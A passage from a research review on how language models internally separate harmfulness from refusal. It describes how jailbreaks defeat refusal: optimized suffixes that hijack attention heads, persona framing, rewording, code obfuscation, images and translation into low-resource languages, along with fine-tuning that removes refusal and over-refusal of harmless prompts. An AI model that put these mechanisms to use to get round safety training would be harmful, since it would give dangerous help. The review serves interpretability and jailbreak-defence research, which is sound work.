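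Without steering, the model answered "No" for a harmless instruction. The researchers then added one of the two directions at a chosen layer. The answer should change to "Certainly" if the direction represents harmfulness, and stay "No" if it only encourages refusal.

For harmless instructions in Qwen2, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". Subtracting the refusal direction tended to produce "Certainly", as one would expect if that direction controls refusing words more than the judgment of harm. For harmful instructions, where the correct answer is "Certainly", subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. Two other wordings of the question gave similar results in Qwen2, as did a separate wording in Llama 3.

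The comparison is flawed, however, because the two conditions differ in where the steering happened as well as in its direction. The researchers added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question. They added the refusal direction to all the input tokens, including the template, because it had almost no effect when they restricted it to the instruction. A further test held the location constant. It took harmful-minus-harmless directions from several token positions and added each to the same tokens before the question. The direction from the last instruction token changed the most answers in both Qwen2 and Llama 3, which supports the claim that harmfulness is easiest to read there.

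Replication has so far succeeded in only one model family. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports that steering along a harm direction flipped 33% of answers in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B it initially flipped 23%, but in a repeat test with vectors of matched length and a random direction as a control, the harm direction flipped none and pushed answers towards "safe".

The same paper also estimates how much of the refusal projection depends on harm, using pairs of closely matched requests, such as one about embezzling an employer's funds and one about managing them honestly. The experiment copies activations from one request into the model's processing of the other and measures how far the refusal projection moves. Copying only the component along the harm direction reproduced about 33% of the full movement in OLMo-3 7B, 38% in Qwen2.5-7B and 59% in Llama-3.1-8B. The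 samples are small (42 pairs for OLMo and 19 for Qwen), and the layers differ between models. Still, a large share of the movement seems to come from something other than this harm direction, possibly wording.

### Harmful requests that get through

If harmfulness and refusal are separate, a jailbreak could lower one without the other. Zhao and colleagues scored three kinds of successful jailbreak on both: adding an optimized string of tokens to the request, inserting the request into a role-play template, and rewording it with persuasive arguments. The added strings and templates generally made the refusal score negative, but in some cases the harmfulness score stayed high. Persuasion sometimes made the harmfulness score negative as well. So jailbreaks with similarly low refusal scores can have different harmfulness scores.

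This suggested a way to catch harmful prompts that the model fails to refuse. The researchers built a detector called Latent Guard, which averages the harmfulness score over all layers and flags a prompt if the average is positive. It needs only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a guard model from Meta. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each detector classified correctly, with Latent Guard first. Each row uses the prompts that that row's model got wrong, so the prompts differ between rows.

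| Model | Added strings | Persuasion | Role-play templates | Refused harmless prompts | Accepted harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100 vs 100 | 41.6 vs 0 | 100 vs 76 | 100 vs 84.4 | 93.9 vs 45.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 91 vs 99.2 | 65 vs 6.8 | 100 vs 50 | 78.5 vs 50 | 59.3 vs 37.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | 100 vs 97.8 | 75 vs 17.8 | 53.5 vs 91.4 | 91.6 vs 50 | 54.6 vs 59.4 |

Latent Guard won 11 of the 15 comparisons and tied one. Its worst loss was on role-play templates in Qwen2, where it performed close to chance.

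Latent Guard did much worse on prompts from other sources. On ToxicChat, a set of real user conversations, it caught 34% of the unsafe prompts on Qwen2 and 31.7% on Llama 3, while Llama Guard caught 47.2%. The Llama 2 version of Latent Guard caught 72.7%, but it correctly passed only 35.3% of the safe prompts. On an OpenAI moderation dataset, the Qwen2 version caught between 20% and 51% of the harmful texts in each of eight categories. After the researchers added a small number of examples from the category being tested (50 in the case they describe), it caught between 83% and 95%.

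The harmfulness score therefore depends on how well its examples cover the type of harm being tested. Zhao and colleagues found a likely reason by computing separate directions for different categories of harm. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with the harmfulness directions for other categories, while the equivalent average for its refusal direction was 0.89. In the reply-inversion task, subtracting the matching harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No" for 100% of harmful prompts in that category, compared with 32% for the political campaigning direction and 52% for the average of all categories' directions.

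In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues tested whether training a model to accept harmful instructions changes how it represents them. They steered the models against the refusal direction to generate compliant answers to harmful instructions, then fine-tuned the models on 50 to 400 of these examples. The models began to accept harmful instructions that were not in the training set, but the harmfulness scores of those instructions barely changed.

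The refusal direction also partly survived the fine-tuning. The researchers subtracted the average activation for accepted harmless instructions from the average for newly accepted harmful ones, both at the last template token. Adding the resulting vector to the activations for harmless instructions still caused refusals, although the effect weakened slightly with more training examples. Activations at the template position therefore still differed between harmful and harmless prompts when the model accepted both, so they don't track behaviour perfectly either.

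### The token that ends the instruction

A more recent finding casts doubt on what the harmfulness projection measures. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues computed harmfulness directions for 1-billion-parameter models from 75 pretraining runs, all given the same safety training. In 71 of the runs, the identity of the instruction's final token explained 97% to 99% of the variation in harmfulness projections between prompts. In the other four, it explained only 3% to 5%, and it is unclear what the direction represents in those runs.

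The likely cause lies in the contrast set. Among the harmful instructions, 84% ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones. Suppose the activation at the last instruction token contains a vector $w$ whenever the instruction ends in a word and a vector $v$ whenever it is harmful. The difference in means is then:

$$v + (0.84 - 0.19)\,w = v + 0.65\,w$$

If $w$ is much longer than $v$, the direction mostly points along $w$, and the projection would mostly depend on how the instruction ends. Such a difference in length is plausible because the activation at a token has to encode which token it is. The refusal direction is less vulnerable to this because the template tokens never vary, but the instruction's final token still explained 19% to 57% of the variation in refusal projections at the last template token.

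The problem could affect several results from Zhao and colleagues, who also took harmful instructions from AdvBench and harmless ones from Alpaca. Their refused harmless prompts came from XSTest, and both examples they print end in question marks, so punctuation may have helped place such prompts with the harmless group. The same problem could also explain the fine-tuning result, because a score that mostly reflects the final token would stay the same whether or not the model still represented the harm.

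The steering results are harder to attribute to punctuation. If the harmfulness direction encoded only the difference between a word and a full stop, adding it should not make Qwen2 say that a harmless request could cause harm. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* also computes its harm direction from matched pairs of requests, and the sample pairs it prints end in the same punctuation. On GPT-OSS, this direction separated harmful from harmless prompts by about five standard deviations. Harmfulness therefore seems to be present at the instruction token, at least in some models, but a contrast set with mismatched endings can hide it.

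Chang and colleagues also tried to remove the final token's effect by comparing only prompts that ended in the same token. Harmfulness projections from different pretraining runs on the same data then had an average correlation of 0.74, about the same as for refusal projections. Some stable information about the prompts remained, but nobody has shown that it concerns harm. Before this correction, differences between models in their harmfulness projections were almost unrelated to differences in which prompts they refused, with correlations of at most 0.14 in absolute value. Chang and colleagues decided not to use the harmfulness direction as a comparison for the refusal direction.

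### Several vectors with the same name

Researchers compute "harmfulness directions" at different token positions and from different contrast sets, so results under that name are not always comparable. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, use the term for a harmful-minus-harmless difference at the final prompt token, which is essentially how Arditi and colleagues compute the refusal direction. Removing this harmfulness direction almost eliminated refusals of harmful prompts in Qwen2.5-7B. *Reactivating Alignment* (2026) uses the name "refusal direction" but calls a text's projection onto it a "harmfulness score". Either measure could drop because the tendency to refuse weakened, even if the harmfulness that Zhao and colleagues measure at the instruction token did not change.

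*AdaSteer* (2025), a defence against jailbreaks, separates harmfulness from refusal in a third way. According to *PatchBench* (2026), it takes both directions from the prompt's last token. The rejection direction comes from comparing harmful prompts that the model refuses with harmful prompts that it accepts, so harmfulness stays roughly constant. The harmfulness direction comes from comparing harmless and harmful prompts that the model accepts, so behaviour stays constant. Replacing the harmfulness direction with the reversed rejection direction left the defence about as good at stopping jailbreaks but made the model less useful on ordinary requests. The two directions therefore differ by more than sign, and the last token seems to carry some information about harm as well as refusal. *HARC* (2026) instead computes both kinds of direction from tokens in the model's response.

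### What the separation means for familiarity

The refused harmless prompts give the familiarity hypothesis some support. Their activations at the last template token resemble those of refused harmful prompts, although their harmfulness scores are low. Something other than harm must be raising the refusal score, and resemblance to refused training examples would explain this. For example, a question about strangling options shares a violent verb with requests that a model has learned to refuse. Xue and colleagues' over-refusal experiment showed that this kind of resemblance can cause refusals.

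But Zhao and colleagues selected these prompts because the model refused them, so we would expect high refusal scores whatever the cause. They also did not measure the prompts' distance from any training data. The pattern may not be general, either. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, harmless prompts that the model refused overlapped with the prompts it answered when projected onto the refusal direction at layer 11, so a familiarity measure based on that layer would have missed the refused prompts.

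Harmful prompts that the model accepts are a bigger problem for the hypothesis, because some have a low refusal score even though the model represents their harm. The low score could still mean that the request is unlike the safety training data, although the model understands it. Wei and colleagues' mismatched generalization mechanism predicts this combination. Their other mechanism, competing objectives, also predicts it, even for a request that closely resembles the training examples.

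For a prompt already known to be harmful, a reliable harmfulness projection would narrow the possible explanations without settling on one:

| Refusal projection | Harmfulness projection | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The model cannot decode the request, the wording disguises the harm, or the harm is mild |
| Low | High | The request is unlike the safety training data, or something in the prompt suppresses refusal |
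| High | Low | The wording triggers refusal although the model barely represents the harm |

The distinction also affects how a developer should respond. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of encoded prompts, notes that refusal rates cannot show whether an encoding damages the model's representation of harm or only the model's later use of that representation. A developer would need more or better safety data in the first case, and would need to repair the link between harmfulness and refusal in the second. The researchers tried to tell the two apart by probing the model's activations but withdrew the attempt as defective.

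The effects of post-training also give a reason to look for familiarity in the refusal projection rather than the harmfulness projection. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) found that a simple classifier can separate harmful from harmless prompts using the activations of base models, before any safety training. The part of the computation that pushes the model towards refusing grew stronger and more specific after post-training. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* found a cosine of only 0.155 between the refusal direction in OLMo-3's chat model and the equivalent direction in its base model. This is above the 0.012 expected for two random directions, but low enough to suggest that post-training built most of the refusal direction.

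If so, the safety training data should affect the refusal projection more than the harmfulness projection, which would depend mainly on pretraining. A regression of refusal projections on distance to the safety training data could therefore control for the harmfulness projection, so that it compares prompts the model represents as about equally harmful. The harmfulness projection would come from a contrast set with matched endings.

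## Do jailbreaks lower the projection because they are unfamiliar?

Many successful jailbreaks lower the refusal projection, but unfamiliar text alone doesn't seem to have this effect. In an experiment on a small model, adding random text to harmful requests left their projections high, while adding a jailbreak string of the same length lowered them to the level of harmless prompts. Other jailbreaks succeed without lowering the projection. A low projection on a jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that the prompt is far from the safety training data.

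### Three explanations for a low score

A jailbreak might score low because the model represents the request as harmful but something else in the prompt stops the refusal response from forming (suppression). Or the model might never represent the request as harmful (misrecognition). The familiarity hypothesis depends on a third explanation, that the prompt is too far from the safety training data for the learned refusal to generalize to it (unfamiliarity).

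These explanations can overlap. An unfamiliar format could hide the harm and so cause misrecognition, or it could leave the harm visible but fail to trigger refusal, which would look like suppression in the activations. The harmfulness projection can help separate suppression from misrecognition, but to test for unfamiliarity, researchers need to vary how unusual the prompt is or what the safety training contains.

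### Random text as a control

Arditi and colleagues varied how odd a prompt looked by adding suffixes to it. One was an adversarial suffix, a mostly meaningless string of tokens that makes a model comply with the harmful request before it. They took 128 harmful instructions that Qwen 1.8B refuses and ran each one unchanged, with the adversarial suffix, and with a fresh random suffix of the same length. They also ran 128 harmless instructions that the model answers. For every run, they measured the cosine similarity between the last token's activation and the refusal direction.

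The cosine was high for the plain harmful instructions and stayed high with random suffixes. With the adversarial suffix, it fell to about the level of the harmless instructions. Neither kind of suffix is likely to resemble anything in the safety training data, so if unfamiliar text were enough to lower the cosine, the random suffixes should have lowered it too. Something specific to the adversarial suffix must have caused the drop.

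This control is a limited test of familiarity. Arditi and colleagues did not measure how far either suffix moved the prompts from Qwen's safety training data, and the adversarial one may have moved them further. The random suffixes also left the original request intact and readable, so the result applies to odd additions to a familiar request. A request written entirely in an unfamiliar form might give a different result. Derya and Sunar found large Mahalanobis distances for suffix jailbreaks, but they computed those distances from the refusal scores themselves, so the distances are not independent evidence of unfamiliarity.

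To see how the suffix worked, Arditi and colleagues examined the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction on harmful instructions. Attention heads are the parts of the model that carry information between tokens. These eight normally attend to the instruction when they update the last token. With the adversarial suffix, they attended mostly to the suffix instead, and their contribution to the refusal direction fell sharply. The low score can therefore be explained without familiarity, because less information about the harmful request reached the position where the model prepares its reply.

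The model may still have represented the harm outside the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues cite a finding by Andy Zou and colleagues (2023) that adversarial suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness. This is compatible with the drop along the refusal direction if harmfulness and refusal are represented separately, as Zhao and colleagues' results on jailbreaks also suggest.

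Arditi and colleagues tested only one suffix on one model with 1.8 billion parameters. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) made a broader comparison, mainly on Gemma2-2B. It found that optimized suffixes influenced the last template token over 1.5 times as strongly as other added text did, including random and arbitrary text.

### Where the refusal signal weakens

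Research on two larger models also points to suppression. In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) collected about 10,000 attacks of several types on Llama-3 8B and Llama-2 7B. They kept only the cases where the model refused the plain request but answered the attacked version, which left 176 pairs for Llama-3 and 378 for Llama-2. They estimated how much each attention head contributed to the refusal direction with and without the attack.

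In Llama-3, 21 heads, mostly in the first four layers, responded to plain harmful requests but weakened under attack. Another 17, mostly in the middle layers, responded more strongly under attack. Llama-2 had a similar split. When the researchers suppressed eight of the heads that attacks weaken, Llama-3 complied with 95% of the requests it had been refusing and Llama-2 with 82%. Suppressing about 20 random heads brought compliance to only 4% and 10%. Weakening a few heads can prevent refusal, although real attacks may also work in other ways.

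Yin and colleagues also traced each head's response to individual tokens. The words of the original request affected both sets of heads about equally, but the tokens added by the attack lowered the response of the weakened heads by about 1.5 standard deviations and raised that of the strengthened heads by about the same amount. So the harmful words still had much the same effect as usual on the weakened heads, and the drop came from the surrounding text, as the suppression explanation predicts.

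Yin and colleagues interpret the strengthened heads as a lasting representation of harm that attacks fail to remove. That is less certain, because those heads grew stronger mainly in response to the attack's tokens and might be detecting the attack format instead of the harm. Activity in the middle layers also fell under attack, by 28% in Llama-3 and 44% in Llama-2. These figures average absolute values, which include pushes away from refusal as well as towards it, so they don't show that the refusal projection stayed high.

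A detector built on the same measurements gives some further evidence that the model's activations still contained information about harm that its behaviour did not reflect. The detector needs no further training and scores each prompt using the internal activations that best separate harmful from harmless prompts. On WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak prompts, the Qwen 7B version reached an F1 score of 0.907, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.483 when the model's own refusals served as the detector.

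### Different jailbreaks, different patterns

Jailbreaks that change the request itself can have other effects. *HARC*, a paper from July 2026, compares three types of jailbreak. Persona framing asks the model to play a character, semantic rewriting makes the request sound more innocent, and code obfuscation disguises it as programming. The paper computes harmfulness and refusal directions from 300 harmful prompts in AdvBench and 300 harmless ones in UltraChat, a conversation dataset. It then plots successful jailbreaks by their projections onto both directions, mainly at layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B.

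| Prompts | Harmfulness projection in Llama | Refusal projection in Llama | Pattern in Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | High | High | High on both |
| Persona framing | High | Low | Moderate to high on both |
| Semantic rewriting | Negative | High | Moderate to high on both |
| Code obfuscation | Low | Low | Overlaps with harmless prompts |

In Llama, persona framing seems to suppress refusal, because the refusal projection drops while the harm remains detectable. Code obfuscation seems to keep the model from recognizing the harm, since its prompts land close to harmless ones. The unfamiliar format could be the reason, but *HARC* does not compare these prompts with safety training data.

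The semantic rewriting results contradict one of the paper's conclusions. *HARC* lists among its contributions the finding that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction while the model processes the prompt, but the rewritten requests kept a high refusal projection in Llama and the model still complied. Elsewhere, *HARC* says that attacks can suppress either direction or both, which fits the Llama results better. The Qwen results are even harder to reconcile with a single rule, because persona framing and rewriting each kept moderate to high scores on both directions.

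The choice of layer may explain part of this. Layer 27 of 32 is in the last fifth of the layers, which Arditi and colleagues exclude when they select a refusal direction. *HARC* chose it because the harmfulness and refusal directions are nearly perpendicular there. The two directions are much closer together around layer 12, where Arditi and colleagues found their refusal direction for the earlier Llama-3 8B. A plot from layer 12 would separate harmfulness from refusal less clearly, so we can't infer the usual refusal projection from the pattern at layer 27.

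*HARC* does show that some patterns extend across layers. Rewritten requests had negative harmfulness projections at nearly every layer of Llama, and the effect was strongest in the last few layers and the first five. The effect in the first five is suspicious because the model has done little processing of a request's meaning by then. The score may partly reflect the prompt's last token, as with the harmfulness directions that Chang and colleagues examined, so punctuation could partly explain why the model appears to misrecognize rewritten requests.

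### Signals that return during the reply

A model may still represent the harm later if the score before its reply is low. *HARC* computed a second pair of harmfulness and refusal directions from the first 32 tokens of replies. In both models, replies to persona and rewriting jailbreaks scored high on both directions, close to replies to plain harmful prompts. Replies to code jailbreaks scored lower but still differed from harmless replies.

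For persona framing in Llama, this means the refusal signal came back after the model had begun to comply. But the comparison probably overstates the recovery, because it measures each type of jailbreak at the token where its signal peaks. A high harmfulness score during the reply may also come from the harmful text the model has just written, so it can't show that the model had recognised the harm in the prompt.

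*HARC* used these results to design a training method that raises the harmfulness and refusal projections together on harmful prompts and their replies, and keeps both low on harmless ones. After this training, persona and rewriting jailbreaks moved into the region of plain harmful prompts. Across four types of attack, the average success rate fell from 43% to 9% in Llama and from 63% to 13% in Qwen. The success rate of code obfuscation fell much less, from 35% to 29% in Llama and from 42% to 34% in Qwen, and its prompts stayed near the harmless ones. The paper attributes this to the weak signal those prompts produce on both directions, which gives the method little to amplify.

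The method also trains the model to write refusals, so the improvement doesn't prove that coupling the directions stopped the attacks. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data lowered the average attack success rate to 16% in Llama and 26% in Qwen. Semantic rewriting attacks on Llama succeeded 5% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 6% after coupling. Coupling had a clearer advantage in reducing unnecessary refusals. On XSTest, Llama refused 3.5% of harmless prompts after coupling, compared with 24% after ordinary fine-tuning and 11% before either.

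### Do jailbreaks land among harmless prompts?

A jailbreak with the same refusal projection as a harmless prompt could still lie far from it in other dimensions. Researchers have examined this directly in models that accept images as well as text, because adding an image often makes these models answer requests they would otherwise refuse.

*Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (Zou, Kang and colleagues, 2025) found that harmful requests with images do produce activations similar to those of harmless ones. The paper tested LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B on requests with an image and on versions in which a caption replaced the image. A simple classifier trained on activations could tell safe requests from unsafe ones with about 90% accuracy for text, but only about 65% for requests with images. The text classifier labelled about 95% of the safe image requests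 and 70% of the unsafe ones as safe.

The image requests as a whole also formed a cluster away from the text-only ones. So adding an image moved activations both towards the safe side and away from text in general, much like the translated request in the earlier two-dimensional example. Harmful image requests that the model didn't refuse had shifted more in the safe direction than those it refused.

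In *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that this result depends on the choice of prompts. Many of the requests used to obtain it have vague text, and only the image conveys the harm. A model may comply because the wording changed or because an idea such as fraud is hard to recognise in a picture. They therefore kept the text explicitly harmful and tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, ShareGPT4V-7B and InternVL-Chat-19B.

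When the text was explicit, LLaVA's activations for successful jailbreaks formed a separate region. The main axis of variation in the activations separated harmless requests from harmful ones, and the second separated harmful requests that the model refused from those it answered. Simple classifiers could identify all three groups almost perfectly from activations in the middle and later layers. Many of the harmful answers included warnings about danger or illegality, which suggests that the model detected the harm at some point, though perhaps only while writing the answer.

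This separation has a possible confound. The researchers sorted harmful requests by whether the model answered them, so the answered requests may have been milder or about different topics. To measure the image's own effect, they compared each request with and without its image:

$$s(x) = \hat{d} \cdot \left(h(\text{image and text}) - h(\text{text alone})\right)$$

Here $h$ is the activation at the last token, and $\hat{d}$ is the unit vector from the average refused harmful request to the average answered one. The result, called the jailbreak-related shift, was larger for successful jailbreaks than for refused requests and close to zero for harmless ones. Moving refused requests along $\hat{d}$ turned 68% to 80% of them into jailbreaks, so the direction affects behaviour as well as predicting it.

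The images also serve as a rough equivalent of the random-suffix control. Wei, Li and colleagues added different amounts of noise to harmful pictures in LLaVA, and clearer pictures caused larger shifts and more jailbreaks. If unfamiliarity alone were responsible, noisier pictures would have had the larger effect, because pure noise is presumably less familiar to the model than a recognisable image. Unfamiliarity may still play some part, since even a blank image raised the jailbreak success rate by 28% on one dataset.

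Whether jailbreaks fall among harmless prompts therefore seems to depend on how visible the harm is. Jailbreaks with explicitly harmful text can form a separate region, as suppression predicts, while those that convey the harm only through an image tend to mix with harmless requests, as misrecognition predicts. The refusal projection could be low in both cases.

### What different types of jailbreak have in common

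The available evidence shows that different types of jailbreak have a shared effect on the model. If unfamiliarity caused the drop in projection, we might expect jailbreaks that rely on unusual formats to affect the model differently from those that set helpfulness against safety. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) studied 25 types of jailbreak on four chat models. For each effective type, they computed a jailbreak vector, the difference in mean activations between jailbroken and plain versions of the same requests.

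Subtracting one jailbreak type's vector from the model's activations usually stopped other types too. On prompts that had all succeeded before, the average success rate fell below 14% for every vector in every model, compared with 57% to 71% for a random vector of the same length. This worked across both categories in *Jailbroken*, mismatched generalization and competing objectives. The types of jailbreak could still have different causes, though. If every type weakens refusal, subtracting its vector will tend to restore refusal, whatever weakened it.

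Ball and colleagues also found that successful jailbreaks scored lower than plain requests along what they call a harmfulness direction in most of the models they tested. They read this direction at the tag that ends the instruction, so it is closer to the refusal direction than to Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction. The size of the drop did not track how often a type of jailbreak worked. A poetry jailbreak produced one of the largest drops but succeeded only 33% of the time on Vicuna 13B, while a persona jailbreak with a smaller drop succeeded 97% of the time on Qwen1.5 14B.

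That comparison is limited because the drops come only from successful attempts. *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs* (2024) compared successful and failed attempts and found that the successful ones moved harmful prompts further towards harmless ones, especially in Llama models. So a lower score may be associated with success among individual attempts, even if it is a poor guide to which types of jailbreak are most effective.

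### Changing what the model was trained on

Most evidence that unfamiliarity matters comes from experiments that control the training data. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained small models on an artificial language in which each input combines an operation with some text. The combination determines whether an input counts as unsafe, much as a request to design a bicycle is harmless but a request to design a bomb is not.

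To imitate an unfamiliar format, the researchers left some operation tokens out of the safety training but included others with the same function, so an unsafe input could have a familiar meaning in an unfamiliar form. They found that the activations of jailbreak inputs resembled those of safe inputs, so the changes that safety training had made to the network had little effect on them. But they describe this as a general property of their jailbreaks, including ones that combine a safe task with an unsafe one. Even in this controlled setting, therefore, activations that look safe are not specific to unfamiliar inputs.

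A defence for a real model gives more direct evidence that coverage matters. *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) fitted a method that steers activations towards refusal on some types of jailbreak and tested it on others, using a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. When the method was fitted only on suffix attacks, AutoDAN jailbreaks scored 35.8 on a 100-point measure of harmful compliance. Adding AutoDAN examples lowered that score to 1.9, while the average for jailbreak types still missing from the fitting data stayed around 30. A learned defence can therefore depend heavily on familiar examples, but this one was added to an already trained model and may generalize less well than safety training does. Safety data seem to matter similarly, since *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* reports that changing them altered which jailbreak prompts worked.

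None of these training experiments tested whether unfamiliar jailbreaks have lower refusal projections than familiar ones. For suffixes, the random control and the changes in attention make suppression the best-supported explanation. Suppression also fits persona framing in Llama. Misrecognition is a better fit for code obfuscation, where unfamiliarity is most plausible as the underlying cause. The explanation may vary between prompts even within one type of jailbreak, as *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) argues. A test using a plain translation of a harmful request should be easier to interpret, since translation changes how familiar the wording is without adding text that might suppress refusal.

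## What happens to the projection in languages with little training data?

Harmful requests tend to have lower refusal projections after translation into languages with little training data, such as Amharic or Khmer. They usually still score above clearly harmless requests in the same language, but often not high enough for the model to refuse. The familiarity hypothesis predicts this drop, but weaker language ability could also explain it. A language that is rare in safety training is usually rare in pretraining as well, so the model may represent the request's meaning less accurately.

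### Why translation is a clean test

Translating a harmful prompt into a language with little training data keeps the request the same, but the model was trained on less text similar to it. A plain translation also avoids the added text that makes many jailbreaks hard to interpret. Researchers can translate a whole set of prompts so that every language has the same mix of topics and severity of harm.

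*LSR* (2026), a safety benchmark for West African languages, explicitly predicts that refusal will weaken most in the languages that safety training covers least. The proposed reason is that harmful prompts in those languages should lie further from the representation of refusal that the model learned from better-covered languages. However, the benchmark measures how often models refuse, not their activations.

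The test can go wrong if the translation softens or garbles the request. Researchers usually check for this by translating the prompts back into English and comparing them with the originals. In the study by Aziz and colleagues, harmful prompts scored between 88 and 96 out of 100 for similarity in meaning, with Khmer the lowest. A high score doesn't guarantee that the translation reads naturally.

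### Refusals and projections both fall

Aziz and colleagues tested three models in 23 languages, which they grouped by share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Ten high-resource languages have more than 1% each, seven medium-resource languages have 0.1% to 1%, and six low-resource languages (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba) have less than 0.1%. The test set for each language had 572 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones, all machine-translated from English. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that each model refused.

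| Model | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6 | 74.4 | 28.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5 | 92.5 | 70.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5 | 69.8 | 32.5 |
| Average | 87.9 | 78.9 | 43.9 |

Some of this fall may reflect poor comprehension. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, was told to count garbled and irrelevant replies as non-refusals, so a model that misunderstood a harmful request would appear to have complied.

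To compare activations, the researchers computed one direction from the ten high-resource languages together. They call it a harmfulness direction, but it is in effect the refusal direction. Removing it cut refusals of harmful prompts in high-resource languages to below 15% in all three models.

In all three models, harmful prompts had lower average projections in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. The projection still separated most harmful prompts from harmless ones, with an AUC above 0.85 in most languages, including some where the model refused few of the harmful prompts.

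Adding the refusal direction to Qwen's activations restored many of the missing refusals. Refusal peaked at a larger addition in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, as we would expect if their harmful prompts started with lower scores.

### A shift, an overlap or a misplaced threshold

A lower average score does not mean that harmful and harmless prompts have become harder to tell apart. Suppose a model refuses every prompt with a projection above 2.75, and compare its scores in three languages:

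| Language | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | AUC | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3, 4, 5 | 0, 1 | 1 | 3 of 3 |
| Language with shifted scores | 1.5, 2, 2.5 | −1, 0 | 1 | 0 of 3 |
| Language with overlapping scores | 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 | 0, 2 | 0.67 | 0 of 3 |

In the language with shifted scores, every harmful prompt still scores above every harmless one, so the AUC is 1. The model refuses nothing only because its threshold is too high for that language. With a threshold of 0.75, it would refuse all three harmful prompts and no harmless ones. In the language with overlapping scores, no threshold would achieve this, because any value low enough for the model to refuse the harmful prompt at 0.5 would also make it refuse the harmless one at 2.

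Real models have no explicit threshold, but their later layers produce a refusal only when the projection is high enough, so the effect is similar.

The harmless prompts also show how much of the shift is related to harm. In the example, the harmless average drops by 1 (from 0.5 to −0.5) and the harmful average drops by 2 (from 4 to 2). The shared drop of 1 could come from anything that sets the language apart, such as its script. Only the extra drop of 1 is specific to harmful prompts, and this is the drop that the familiarity hypothesis concerns, because the model hasn't learned to refuse harmless prompts.

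The results from Aziz and colleagues probably involve some overlap as well as a shift. Refusals of harmless prompts rose from about 1% in high-resource languages to about 10% in low-resource ones, or 6.5% without Yoruba, whereas they should have become rarer if all scores had only moved down. But the judge's mistakes could account for much of that rise. Humans who checked 600 replies in low-resource languages found that the judge had labelled about 7% of the non-refusals as refusals.

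### What recalibration fixed

If the main problem is a misplaced threshold, a few examples in the target language should be enough to correct it. Aziz and colleagues kept the direction from the high-resource languages but chose a new threshold for each low-resource language. One or two harmful and harmless examples often made the projection better at classifying harmful prompts. With so few examples, changing the threshold usually worked better than computing a new direction from the target language.

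A better threshold for the classifier doesn't change the model's behavior, so the researchers also built a method that steers the model. A classifier based on ten directions from the high-resource languages judges whether the prompt is harmful. The method adds the refusal direction to the activations if the prompt is judged harmful and removes that direction otherwise. With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each target language, refusals of harmful prompts in the low-resource languages rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from 9.9% to 12.7%.

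Without examples from the target language, the method still widened the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts in Qwen and Gemma. In Llama, the gap shrank from 26.6 to 19.0 percentage points without those examples and grew to 41.5 only with them.

About a third of the harmful low-resource prompts still got no refusal. In Gemma, the classifier had misclassified 94% of these unrefused prompts as harmless. In Qwen, it had correctly flagged 68% of them, but the model answered despite the steering. This was clearest in Amharic, where the classifier flagged 84% of harmful prompts in Qwen, yet 52% of all harmful prompts remained unrefused after steering. Either the method added too little of the direction, or raising the projection has less effect on refusal in Amharic. If the second explanation is right, even a corrected projection would be a poor guide to how the model responds.

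### The case for weaker separation

An earlier study, *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), attributed more of the problem to overlap. Wang, Wang and colleagues translated the prompts that Arditi and colleagues had used into 13 languages to create PolyRefuse, the dataset that Aziz and colleagues later extended. Removing the English refusal direction made models comply with harmful requests far more often in every language. Directions computed from German, Chinese and Thai prompts worked about as well, and compliance usually approached or exceeded 90%.

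The same direction controls refusal in many languages, which is a good reason to score translated prompts on an English refusal direction. Wang and colleagues proposed that translation still works as an attack because harmful and harmless prompts are less clearly separated outside English, which weakens the refusal signal. In their plots, the harmful prompts that models answered lay between the refused prompts and the harmless ones.

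The original study measured separation with the silhouette score, which compares each prompt's distance to its own group with its distance to the other group. The score approaches 1 when the groups are tight and far apart and is near 0 when they overlap. A follow-up, *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026), repeated the analysis on a larger Qwen model and added Belarusian, Tajik and Bashkir.

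| Study and model | Language | Compliance with harmful prompts | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | English | 1.9% | 0.496 |
| | German | 3.5% | 0.218 |
| | Thai | 10.0% | 0.241 |
| | Chinese | 11.9% | 0.227 |
| | Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.317 |
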